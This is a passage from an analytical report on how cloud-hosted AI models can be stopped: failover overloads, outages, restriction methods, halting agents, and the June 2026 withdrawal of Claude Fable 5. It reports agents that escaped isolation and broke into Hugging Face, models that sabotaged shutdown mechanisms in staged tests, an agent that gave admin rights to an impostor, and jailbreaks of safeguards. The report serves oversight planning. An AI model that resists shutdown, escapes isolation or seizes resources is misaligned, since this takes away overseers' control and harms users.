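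How much of the lost traffic the two remaining providers can take depends heavily on how busy they were beforehand. At 60 percent utilisation, they could take all of it, but at 90 percent they could take only a sixth. Providers don't normally publish these figures, and demand changes during the day, so the same order might cause an overload at 11 a.m. but not at 3 a.m.

Suppose 24 of the 40 units move. The surviving providers then receive 84 units of requests but can serve only 75, so 9 units fail. If the servers reject requests at random, about 6.4 of those 9 units come from the surviving providers' existing customers. As more organisations arrange backups, more traffic moves and more requests fail. A hot backup that works when one vendor tests it may fail when everyone switches to their backups at once.

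Limits on individual accounts provide some protection, because a displaced customer with a low limit will reach it before crowding out anyone else. The loss then stays with the customers of the stopped model, and the insurer keeps running.

Retries can turn a small shortage into a large one. If every failed request is sent again a second later, the 84 units become 93, then 102, without any new demand. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 simulated agents against an imitation provider that returned a temporary error. All 100 agents waited the same fixed interval and retried at the same moment, which used up the provider's request limit each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, even though the original fault was momentary. The remedy is to make each agent wait longer after every failure and add a random delay, so that the agents don't all retry at once. Pandey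 and Singh also recommend a circuit breaker, a rule that stops sending requests for a while when too many fail.

The experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would occur. Its agents all ran the same code and shared one gateway, the software that passes requests to several providers, so they were more synchronised than thousands of separate companies would be. The outcome would also depend heavily on the error message that a closed endpoint returns. Software commonly repeats a request after a message meaning "temporarily unavailable" and gives up after one meaning "no such model". A provider carrying out an interruption can send the second message with no extra effort.

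Failover can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pandey and Singh's test system kept conversation histories in one shared store and sent them to the fallback model when the main one failed. Nearly all conversations continued correctly when there were five at a time, but only about 28 percent did when there were 100, because the fallback was receiving fragments of other people's conversations. Every request still came back marked as successful. In a hospital, the same fault might have given one patient a reply based on another's message, and an ordinary monitoring screen would have shown nothing wrong.

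Pandey and Singh also cite a bug reported by users of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. LiteLLM counted requests in progress but could fail to subtract those that ended in an error at the provider. After enough errors, the count reached its limit and the gateway refused all requests on the affected customer's key, even though none was in progress. An organisation with this bug could remain offline after its provider had recovered. The catalogue contains only five faults, and Pandey and Singh found two of them with a system built to stress retries and conversation histories. They acknowledge that this biases the catalogue, which is best read as a list of things to test before relying on a fallback.

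### Stopping a model is not the same as losing a provider

In the overload example, the first provider lost everything, including its hardware, but an order to stop one model leaves the hardware running. Suppose the provider's newest model handled 25 of its 40 units of traffic and older models handled the other 15. After the order, its machines can still handle 50 units, but the older models need only 15, so 70 percent of its capacity is idle. It can load an earlier version onto the idle machines and serve the 25 units itself. None of that traffic has to go to a rival, so the insurer that uses GPT is unaffected.

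Several things could prevent this. The earlier version may have the same hazard, or the order may cover it too. Customers or the provider would also have to redirect requests that still name the stopped version. The earlier version may also need more hardware for each answer. If it needed 50% more, the 25 units would become 37.5. With the 15 for the older models, the provider would need 52.5 units, slightly more than the 50 it has.

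An order against everything a developer sells is closer to the loss of a provider than to the loss of one model. A host cloud could still use the freed servers for other companies' models, because services such as Bedrock already offer those models. Machines in the developer's own data centres would stand idle unless the developer agreed to run someone else's model. The US order of June 2026 named two models, so earlier versions could in principle have replaced them.

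### What AWS's outage in October 2025 showed

The best-documented case of a failure spreading through a shared cloud is an AWS outage that did not involve AI. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in the company's Northern Virginia region. An automatic program that was running unusually late replaced a new list of network addresses with an old one. Another program then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This left DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on, with no address in the region.

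A supply cascade followed immediately, as services that needed DynamoDB could not open new connections to it. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre product heard busy tones or silence. Heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. Customers who kept copies of their database tables in other regions could still use them, but those copies exchanged updates with Virginia only after a long delay.

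Engineers fixed the original fault by 2:25 am, when they restored the addresses, but the disruption continued until 2:20 pm, much of it caused by overload. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them. When it tried to reconnect to them all, the attempts took so long that they timed out, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Engineers got the system working again by limiting new work and restarting machines.

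New servers then came into use before their network settings had arrived, so they failed health checks even though nothing was wrong with them. The automatic failover system responded by taking healthy equipment out of service, and some customers' remaining equipment couldn't carry the load. At 9:36 am the engineers switched automatic failover off, which solved the problem.

The outage is good evidence for supply cascades, and for overload caused by retries and backlogs inside one company. It isn't evidence that customers would overload a rival provider, since the overloaded systems belonged to AWS. It also suggests that a provider should readmit customers gradually after an interruption. If a regulator lets a model return after two weeks, customers may send two weeks of postponed work in the first hour.

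Virtual servers that customers had started before the outage kept running throughout, because they no longer needed the broken part. AI services look more fragile because every new request needs a working model. A product can therefore fail within seconds of the model stopping.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026 Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, all failed within about an hour and a half of one another. The times below come from the companies' notices, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and from Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026), which copies the status notices of the coding tool Cursor.

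| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 13:23 | 16:16 | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:00 | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| Cursor | 14:17 | 16:31 | Problem at Anthropic |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with further errors until 16:55 | Routing error |

Cursor is the clearest case of an outage spreading from a model supplier to its customers. In a notice, Cursor blamed an "upstream Anthropic issue" for errors in requests to five Claude models. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor also blamed Grok. Cursor offers models from several companies, which probably limited the damage, but some users still saw errors or lost a step of an agent's work.

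The morning's failures may have been part of a larger cascade. Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, and Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to lease computing power from SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. If Anthropic was one of them, the Memphis failure would have spread from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, then to Cursor, and finally to a programmer whose agent stopped halfway through a task.

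The link between Memphis and Claude remains unconfirmed. Anthropic described the cause of Claude's outage only as an infrastructure issue, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* notes that no company connected the incidents. CircleID calls Grok's failure the earliest confirmed one but lists Claude's as starting seven minutes earlier. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's notices, puts the first at 13:26. Such times often depend on when an alarm went off or somebody wrote a notice, so a gap of a few minutes is weak evidence of which system failed first. A supply cascade from Memphis to Claude is plausible, perhaps more likely than not, but the evidence is too weak to cite it as an established case.

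The evidence that displaced users overloaded ChatGPT is weaker. ChatGPT failed more than an hour after Claude and Grok, which would fit a wave of new users, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, which could have happened without heavy traffic. Complaints about Google's Gemini also rose, and Google reported trouble with newly created API keys. A rush of developers seeking a substitute could explain this, but no source has shown that there was one. An older, thinly documented incident is more suggestive. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* reports that the AI search service Perplexity ran out of capacity because of a surge in requests on a day when ChatGPT and Claude were both down, but it doesn't establish where the extra requests came from.

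Whatever the cause, the overlap mattered to anyone who planned to use one provider as a backup for another. Duke University's IT office told users that ChatGPT and other services relying on OpenAI's models were failing. Duke OIT later reported in *AI* (2026) that Claude was having problems too. A department that kept Claude in reserve for a ChatGPT outage might have found both unreliable that morning.

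The outage also differed from an interruption of a single model because older versions of Claude failed along with the newest ones. Both Cursor's notice and IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) list Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, as one would expect if the versions shared the faulty infrastructure. If Anthropic had withdrawn only Fable 5.1, it could have used the freed machines to run Opus 4.8, and many of Cursor's users could have switched to that. In that way the outage makes the loss of one model look more disruptive than it would be. But it lasted only about three hours and was over by half past nine that morning in San Francisco, so it understates the disruption a longer stop would cause.

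## How narrowly a cloud-hosted model can be stopped

The outage of 3 September 2026 hit several versions of Claude at once, whoever was using them. A deliberate stop can be much narrower. Anthropic could in principle cut off one account, feature or version and leave everything else running, but a company can only separate users it can tell apart. AWS can tell one vendor's account from another's, but not the patients whose messages arrive through the same account, so a stop aimed at one person may also cut off a hospital's access.

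### Five ways to restrict a model

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five types: limits on users, limits on frequency of access, limits on capabilities, limits on uses, and shutdown. An operator can combine them. They differ in what the operator has to know or control, and in who suffers when the operator makes a mistake.

An operator can limit users with a blocklist, which shuts out named accounts, or an allowlist, which admits only named accounts. To block a dangerous user, the operator must know which account they use and recognise them if they open another. Suppose someone types questions about nerve gas into the hospital's scheduling chat. AWS sees the questions coming from the vendor's account, and blocking that account would cut off every hospital the vendor serves. An allowlist cuts off people the operator has forgotten or never heard of. In one of O'Brien and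 colleagues' scenarios, a developer exempts the safety-critical customers it approved beforehand, then has to contact the ones it missed. The hospital could easily be overlooked both times, because it isn't the developer's customer.

A frequency limit caps the number of requests, tool calls, end users or applications. The operator only has to count these, so it can act before it knows who is dangerous. This suits hazards that grow with volume, such as mass-produced disinformation. It is a poor defence against someone designing a pathogen, who may need only twenty good answers in a week. A cap of 100 requests an hour would not hinder that person, but it would block most bookings at a busy hospital that might need 400 requests an hour.

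An operator can limit a model's capabilities by filtering dangerous answers, switching off fine-tuning, or shortening the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The operator must know which ability is dangerous and be able to detect or remove it without breaking the rest. Removal is difficult because, as O'Brien and colleagues note, training a model on human feedback steers it away from dangerous answers but leaves the underlying ability in place. A shorter context window breaks any application whose prompts no longer fit.

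Filters are more precise, but when dangerous requests are rare, even a good filter blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks one in a thousand harmless ones would stop 950 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so about 99 percent of what it blocks would be harmless. Most of these mistakes would affect virologists, hospital laboratories and security engineers, because their work looks most like the hazard.

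An operator can limit how the model is used by forbidding certain purposes, offering a version trained for one narrow task, or removing tools such as web browsing. Forbidding a purpose works only if the operator knows what each customer is doing, which means asking customers and checking their answers. A customer who lies about a high-stakes use may keep access that an honest customer would lose. Tools are a little easier to control because the provider can see the name and description a vendor has given each one, though it can't see what the vendor's software does when the model calls it.

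Shutdown takes the model away from everyone who uses it. The operator must control every copy, but does not need to know who uses the model, what they use it for or what it can do. Shutdown ranges from withdrawing one version to switching off the machines or deleting the model, and the operator may also bar the model's return until independent reviewers approve.

The less an operator understands a hazard, the more broadly it has to restrict the model. A fast failure may not leave enough time to understand it. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. They suggest using mild measures, such as filtering, when the evidence is weak, and shutting the model down only when the evidence is strong. This is reasonable for most hazards, but it assumes that a mild measure would help.

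### What the provider cannot see

A cloud account identifies whoever pays the bill, but it doesn't normally record the nationality of the customer's employees, let alone of the customer's own users. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026).

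Resellers make it harder to block a single user. A scheduling vendor, for example, could attach a code for each patient to its requests, which would let the provider block one patient and keep serving the others. This works only if the vendor has agreed to share such data and can identify its users. If the request passes through a translation firm first, that firm must forward the code as well. In an emergency, the provider would probably have to phone the vendor and ask it to find the user, which is slow if the vendor is small and it is outside working hours.

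Limits on how long providers keep data also make targeting difficult. Suppose a provider deletes requests after thirty days. If its filter flags a question about growing a virus, staff can review the past month but not the earlier, innocuous questions that may have led up to it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that attackers can spread their steps so far apart that defenders never connect them. Keeping data longer would help, but the same records would contain hospital patients' private messages, which gives many customers good reason to want them deleted.

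The records may also be in several places. O'Brien and colleagues point out that monitoring has to cover the developer, its partners, the cloud companies and perhaps the downstream applications. Anthropic has no access to Bedrock's machines, so someone who splits a project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API might look harmless to both Amazon and Anthropic unless the two companies share what they see.

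### Copies, regions and versions

Several clouds offer Claude alongside Anthropic's own API, so stopping it on one service leaves it running on the others. A blocked customer with accounts elsewhere could regain access within minutes, and a gateway that switches providers automatically might move the requests before the customer's staff noticed the block.

A government that wants to stop a model only within its own borders could have the servers there closed or have providers refuse service to customers there, and these measures affect different people. If Germany ordered AWS to close the model's servers in Frankfurt, a German vendor using Bedrock's global endpoint would probably notice nothing, because AWS would answer its requests from another region. But a vendor that had paid extra to keep its patients' data in Frankfurt would lose service.

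Refusing customers by location works better for a consumer product than for an API. OpenAI could block Italy in 2023 because people using ChatGPT connected to it directly from Italian internet addresses. With an API, requests come from the address of the vendor's server. An Italian block would miss a hospital in Milan whose vendor keeps its server in Ireland, but would cut off a Brazilian clinic whose vendor rents a server in Milan. Routing settings may not match national borders either. For example, Google's EU-wide setting for newer Claude models can't single out Italy.

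The model's version is much easier to isolate, because every request specifies it and the provider doesn't need to know anything about the customer. But stopping one version may not remove the hazard. Perez describes Claude Fable 5 as the same model as Claude Mythos 5 with added filters, so anyone worried about the underlying model would have to stop both. If the hazard came only from Mythos 5's lack of those filters, stopping Mythos 5 would be enough.

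Stopping hardware is less precise than stopping a version of the model. Perez notes that a customer's "server" may be one of several sharing a physical machine. Switching off that machine could stop other models and other customers' work while the target model kept running elsewhere.

### Agents with their tasks half done

Interrupting ordinary requests loses a few answers, but interrupting agents can leave the outside world worse off than if they had finished or never started. Perez explains this by separating the model from the program that runs it. The model only produces an instruction to send an email, and the program, which holds the password to the email account, sends it. Stopping the model prevents new instructions but doesn't recall those already given.

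Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 pension payments to a new bank. It has cancelled 600 of the old payment orders and set up 550 new ones when the provider stops the model. Fifty pensioners now have no payment order at either bank. The program running the agent may respond to the stop by switching to another company's model and continuing. This would be welcome if only the first model were hazardous, since the pensioners would get their money, but it would defeat the stop if the task itself were the hazard.

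Perez identifies six places to halt a running agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server running the agent, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Several companies usually control these between them. Cutting off one tool may cause the agent to try another, and shutting down the agent's server doesn't prevent someone from starting it elsewhere. Halting the agent at any of the six places doesn't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

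An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to find the right place to intervene. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The agents had been communicating through a shared store of software components. Perez acknowledges that this store is another place to intervene, in addition to his six.

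Agents might also resist a stop. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials across 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of runs to finish a task. Another study, which used more realistic and harmless situations, found resistance to shutdown in about 16 percent of cases. Both results come from staged tests, which don't measure how often this happens in real use. Resistance is also less of a problem at the provider's endpoint than on the agent's own computer, because a model normally has no access to the systems that control whether its provider keeps running it. Perez recommends basing the stop on controls the agent can't alter, such as the provider's power to revoke a password.

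Those controls also need protection, because an attacker could use a stop command that works for anybody to cut off a hospital's access to the model. In one case Perez describes, an agent deleted its own files and gave its administrator's rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to the owner's.

If the hazard allows a few minutes' delay, a provider could refuse new tasks, let each agent finish its current step and save a record, then withdraw the model. The US Federal Aviation Administration did something similar when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing". An agent has no obvious equivalent of a landing, so the vendor would have to define one in advance, perhaps the end of each pensioner's transfer.

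### Where to make the cut

The table compares five places where somebody could stop a model. The entries are rough judgements based on how each control works, not measured timings, and they apply only if the provider still controls the model.

| Where | Speed | Certainty | Collateral loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Minutes, once someone has identified it | Low if the user can open another account or the model itself is at fault | Everyone who shares the account |
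| Endpoint, for one version | Minutes | High on that service, but other services may still offer the model | Every user of that version on the service |
| Host cloud | Minutes to hours, because another company must act | High on that cloud only | Every customer who reaches the model through that cloud |
| Data centre | Probably hours, if staff move other work first | Low if the model also runs elsewhere | Other models and customers using the same machines |
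| Power supply | Minutes to hours, depending on backup power | Low if the model also runs elsewhere | Everything in the building, and perhaps its neighbours |

A more drastic stop isn't necessarily more certain. Cutting the power to one data centre wouldn't stop the model, because the global endpoint would send requests to the others. Perez adds that a power cut may destroy the logs investigators need to work out what happened. For an API model whose provider cooperates, closing the version on every service gives the most certainty for the least collateral loss, but it is difficult to get every company that runs the model to act together.

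Physical controls become more useful when the operator refuses to cooperate or has lost control of its software. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine what governments would need for a coordinated halt to dangerous AI work. They rate the technical readiness of each measure as high if no technological hurdle remains, medium if it needs significant effort, and low if it lacks a working prototype or important parts remain undefined. They rate restrictions at the data centre, such as switches that disable the chips, as high and restrictions built into the chips as low.

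Monitoring or restricting AI work through software also rates low, because Barnett and colleagues are considering a worldwide halt. Inspectors would then have to find out what possibly dishonest operators were running on their chips, and those operators could tamper with the software. A provider that chooses to interrupt its own model doesn't face this problem and can close an endpoint in minutes. The ratings, which the paper calls preliminary, are therefore much more relevant to an interruption that a company tried to evade than to an ordinary one.

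Their appendix on emergencies considers a dangerous, out-of-control AI system. If it is confined to data centres, shutting it down is relatively straightforward. If it has spread to many personal computers, they are unsure that anyone could shut it down. The last resorts they suggest studying include cutting off parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics across a wide area. Either could harm the hospital more than losing its scheduling software would. A provider can avoid the need for these measures by keeping the weights secure.

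### Escalators, chemical plants, railways and agents

Perez compares AI with older machines that people have had to learn to stop. He describes four "paradigms" and asks of each what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

The red emergency button on an escalator is a simple way to stop a machine. Anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is usually safe, but people still may not press it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and people walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, after the transit authority had run a campaign about the buttons, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Publicising the buttons also carries a risk, because a needless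 emergency stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once did not advertise its buttons because it feared pranks.

A chemical plant has to be shut down in sequence because it holds materials under heat and pressure, and suddenly cutting the power could cause the explosion or toxic leak that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff follow an order that has to be worked out before the emergency, and automatic systems take the plant to a safe state if a reading passes a limit.

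A railway has to coordinate stops across its network, because a stationary train endangers the one behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, placing small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. If a passenger on a modern London train pulls the alarm between stations, the train keeps moving, and the driver decides whether to continue to the next platform. This is sensible, but passengers need to know about it. At Holland Park in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, passengers pulled the alarm and saw little response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

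Perez's last pattern is the distributed stop, which he applies to AI agents. The developer, the organisation using the agent and the companies running the machines each control only a part, so none of them can stop the whole agent alone. The agent may also work around an attempt to stop it.

Stopping a model API that only answers questions is more like stopping a railway than an escalator. As with an escalator, the provider can stop it quickly without damaging the model. But a patient who sees it misbehave has no button to press, and the people most at risk from the stop are elsewhere. The provider can halt its own service safely and still cause trouble for a hospital that depends on it, just as a stalled train endangers people who aren't on it.

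The main difference is that a railway controller knows where the other trains are, while the provider has no list of the hospitals behind its vendors. It therefore can't warn them directly or judge which would suffer most. It can at least tell its own customers, clearly and immediately, that the stop is deliberate and may last. Otherwise, a vendor that sees only unexplained errors may wait for the service to return when it should be calling in staff.

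Under the railway's 1898 rules, a driver who heard a charge explode and saw no further signal had to act as if there were a danger signal. A vendor could similarly design its software to put each task into a safe state whenever it loses contact with the model, perhaps by passing appointments to a receptionist. The software would then be ready for an interruption even if the provider gave no warning.

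Unlike a simple request, an agent halfway through a pension transfer has to be shut down in steps, as a chemical plant does, and control over it is distributed in the way Perez describes. A frontier model usually serves both simple requests and long-running agents through the same endpoint, so one order to stop it may require all of these approaches at once. The quickest way to stop the question-answering traffic could do the most damage to the agents.

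### When the hazard is present in every use

Restricting only some uses of a model assumes that the others are safe. O'Brien and colleagues test this assumption with a scenario in which a model takes other customers' computing power while trying to design an antiviral drug. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 percent of answers are irrelevant to the question, and the share then rises towards 30 percent. An automatic rule, triggered when customers reject 3 percent of answers, closes the API to everyone except a small allowlist of essential users.

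The essential users still get unrelated answers about 15 percent of the time. Staff notice that these answers all concern biology, and a few customers confirm that they never asked about it. By 5 a.m. the staff have concluded that someone or something has hacked the system, but they don't know what. They shut the model down completely, without waiting for the chief executive to wake up.

None of the narrower limits would have ended the hazard. There was no malicious user to block, and a cap on requests would have slowed the model's misuse of computing power without stopping it. Filtering out the unrelated answers might have hidden the only visible symptom.

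How much an allowlist helps depends on whether the harm accumulates or a single occurrence is enough. If each bad answer causes a small, separate harm, removing 99 percent of the traffic removes roughly 99 percent of the harm. Now suppose that one request in a million, at random, sets off something catastrophic. At ten million requests a day, it is almost certain to happen on the first day. With 1 percent of the traffic left, the chance on any given day is

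1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10 percent. Over thirty days it rises to about 95 percent. The allowlist may give investigators a few useful hours, but keeping it open for a month would be nearly as dangerous as never having acted.

An allowlist also works only if attackers can't take over the approved accounts. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers have found ways around a model's safeguards. The developer considers keeping trusted customers connected but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and keep using the model. The hospital would lose access because its security might not be good enough, even if nobody there had misused the model.

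A narrower option than shutdown may still exist, but it has to limit what the model can do for every user. The model in the antiviral scenario could take over other requests only because it had internet access. Removing that access might have ended the hazard while leaving many simple uses intact. The developer later proposes a similar limit for the rest of the industry, under which no existing model trained with more than 70 percent as much computing power as this one would have internet access. At 5 a.m., however, nobody knew the model was responsible, so nobody could be confident that disconnecting it would be enough.

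The same uncertainty can rule out going back to an earlier version of the model, which would be the most convenient fallback. The developer refuses to bring back any earlier version until it has checked whether that version could behave the same way. Until then, the hospital would need to use another company's model or have a receptionist do the work by phone.

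## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, but left its older ones alone. Customers who lost Fable 5 could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which was much less disruptive than losing a whole provider. The order was still very broad, since a restriction on foreign nationals stopped both models for everyone.

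### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the general public, with filters that blocked dangerous requests, including many about cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacked some of those filters and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through the programme by early June. Fable 5 spread faster, and was available on its first day through services including the Claude API, AWS and Microsoft Foundry, according to *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (InfoQ, 2026).

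On Thursday evening Amazon, which hosts Claude on its cloud and is a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a way round the new model's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes the next day, relying mostly on unnamed sources. At least five other companies called officials, who spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. At 1 pm Eastern time, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe, but Anthropic left them running.

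The written order arrived after the phone call, at 5:21 pm according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, so the 90-minute deadline came from the call. By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable 5.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed a limited group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. The public had used Fable 5 for a little over three days before losing access for about eighteen days.

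### How an order about foreign nationals reached everyone

The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model to any location outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Foreign persons included citizens of allied countries and many of Anthropic's own employees. Breaking the rule would bring financial and civil penalties.

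To comply, Anthropic needed to know each user's nationality, but its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check this in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer living in Seattle would still have had access.

Resale made the problem worse. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could also cover API calls from a company's internal tools, if a foreign employee or contractor could use the model through them. Anthropic might have tried to block every company with a foreign employee, but this would have spared very few. Suppose one worker in twenty is a foreign national, spread evenly across firms. The chance that a firm with 50 staff employs at least one is

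1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

That Friday evening, withdrawing the models completely was the only safe way to comply. With more time, customers could perhaps have set up separate credentials for staff whose citizenship they had checked. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* reports that Anthropic described a selective block as infeasible at short notice, which leaves open whether it could have built one in a month.

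Officials may not have minded, since they had asked for exactly this result a few hours earlier. One of them told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. But the National Security Agency was using the latest version of Mythos, and Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) lists it among those affected. Taking a cybersecurity tool away from the NSA works against strengthening the government's defences, so at least some of the collateral loss was probably unintended.

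### The dispute over the hazard

The public learned the government's case mainly from unnamed officials, who feared that hostile users could get past the safeguards of a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. One official told Axios that other models did not pose a comparable threat because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set. According to Mondaq, Lutnick's legal grounds included the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Whether export-control law supports such an order is disputed.

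In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also complains that Anthropic did not take requests to fix the problem seriously enough. Several sources add that the government had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. People close to the company reply that it had notified the government of the release several times without hearing an objection, received no details in the first call, and never refused to fix anything.

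Anthropic objected that, by 12 June, the government had described the bypass only verbally, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It said no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and it suspected that no company could prevent every narrower jailbreak. It argued that if each narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

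Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and many weaker models could identify them too. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that all eight other models it tried could do the same, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If the tests were fair, the examples in the report did not depend on anything special about Fable 5.

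They are weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because they don't show what a skilled attacker could have achieved by taking it further. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denies this, and says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre consider Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Much of the disagreement arose because officials were worried about what an attacker might do with the model, while Anthropic based its defence on what the researchers had shown.

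### What stopped downstream

The shutdown confirmed that Anthropic needed AWS to take its models off Bedrock. AWS said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces AWS's notice, which told customers they could keep using every other model "in full confidence". IsDown, which tracks outages at many services, labelled the event "minor" and filed it under Northern Virginia, so a vendor that watched only for problems in Frankfurt could easily have missed it.

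The withdrawal also affected products built on the models. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across all versions of Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day, and told users that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were unaffected. Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry evidently lost Fable 5 as well, since Anthropic promised on 30 June to restore it there. The evidence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, is weaker. HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), a write-up of a consultant's commentary, says that the order affected some access to it.

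Many users presumably moved to Opus 4.8, but it is hard to say how many, or whether they chose to. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions failed while new requests "quietly fell back" to the older model. This is plausible, because the Claude chatbot had been sending Opus 4.8 the questions that Fable 5's filters blocked since the launch. A silent switch keeps a product working, but a customer who doesn't know about it may spend a day trying to find out why the answers got worse.

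Anthropic's two statements and the notices from AWS and GitHub give no count of failed requests, abandoned tasks or affected customers, though a systematic measurement of the losses may exist elsewhere. Anthropic wrote that the government had recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but this describes who could use Fable 5, not who depended on it. Companies can produce better figures. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4 percent and a peak of 30.85 percent over about four and a half hours when the model failed by accident on 16 July. For the June withdrawal, GitHub published an apology but no comparable figures.

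Much of the writing on the business impact was advice. Lawyers writing in National Law Review told companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems that still called the withdrawn models, and to check any software that automatically adopts the latest model. Automatic adoption is a real weakness. If a scheduling vendor had set its software to use the newest Claude model, patients' messages could have started going to Fable 5 on Tuesday without anyone deciding this, and bookings could have failed on Friday. But the lawyers were listing possible failures, and did not report that any hospital had lost bookings.

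### A weak test of cascading failure

Few organisations can have become very dependent on Fable 5 in three days, which is too short for most vendors to adapt their prompts, let alone for a bank to approve a new model. Anthropic also kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the filters. The company admitted that this policy had real drawbacks with customers, and it may have kept away some with sensitive records. Subscribers also had reason to treat the model as a trial. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) notes that ordinary plans included it only until 22 June, after which users would have to pay extra.

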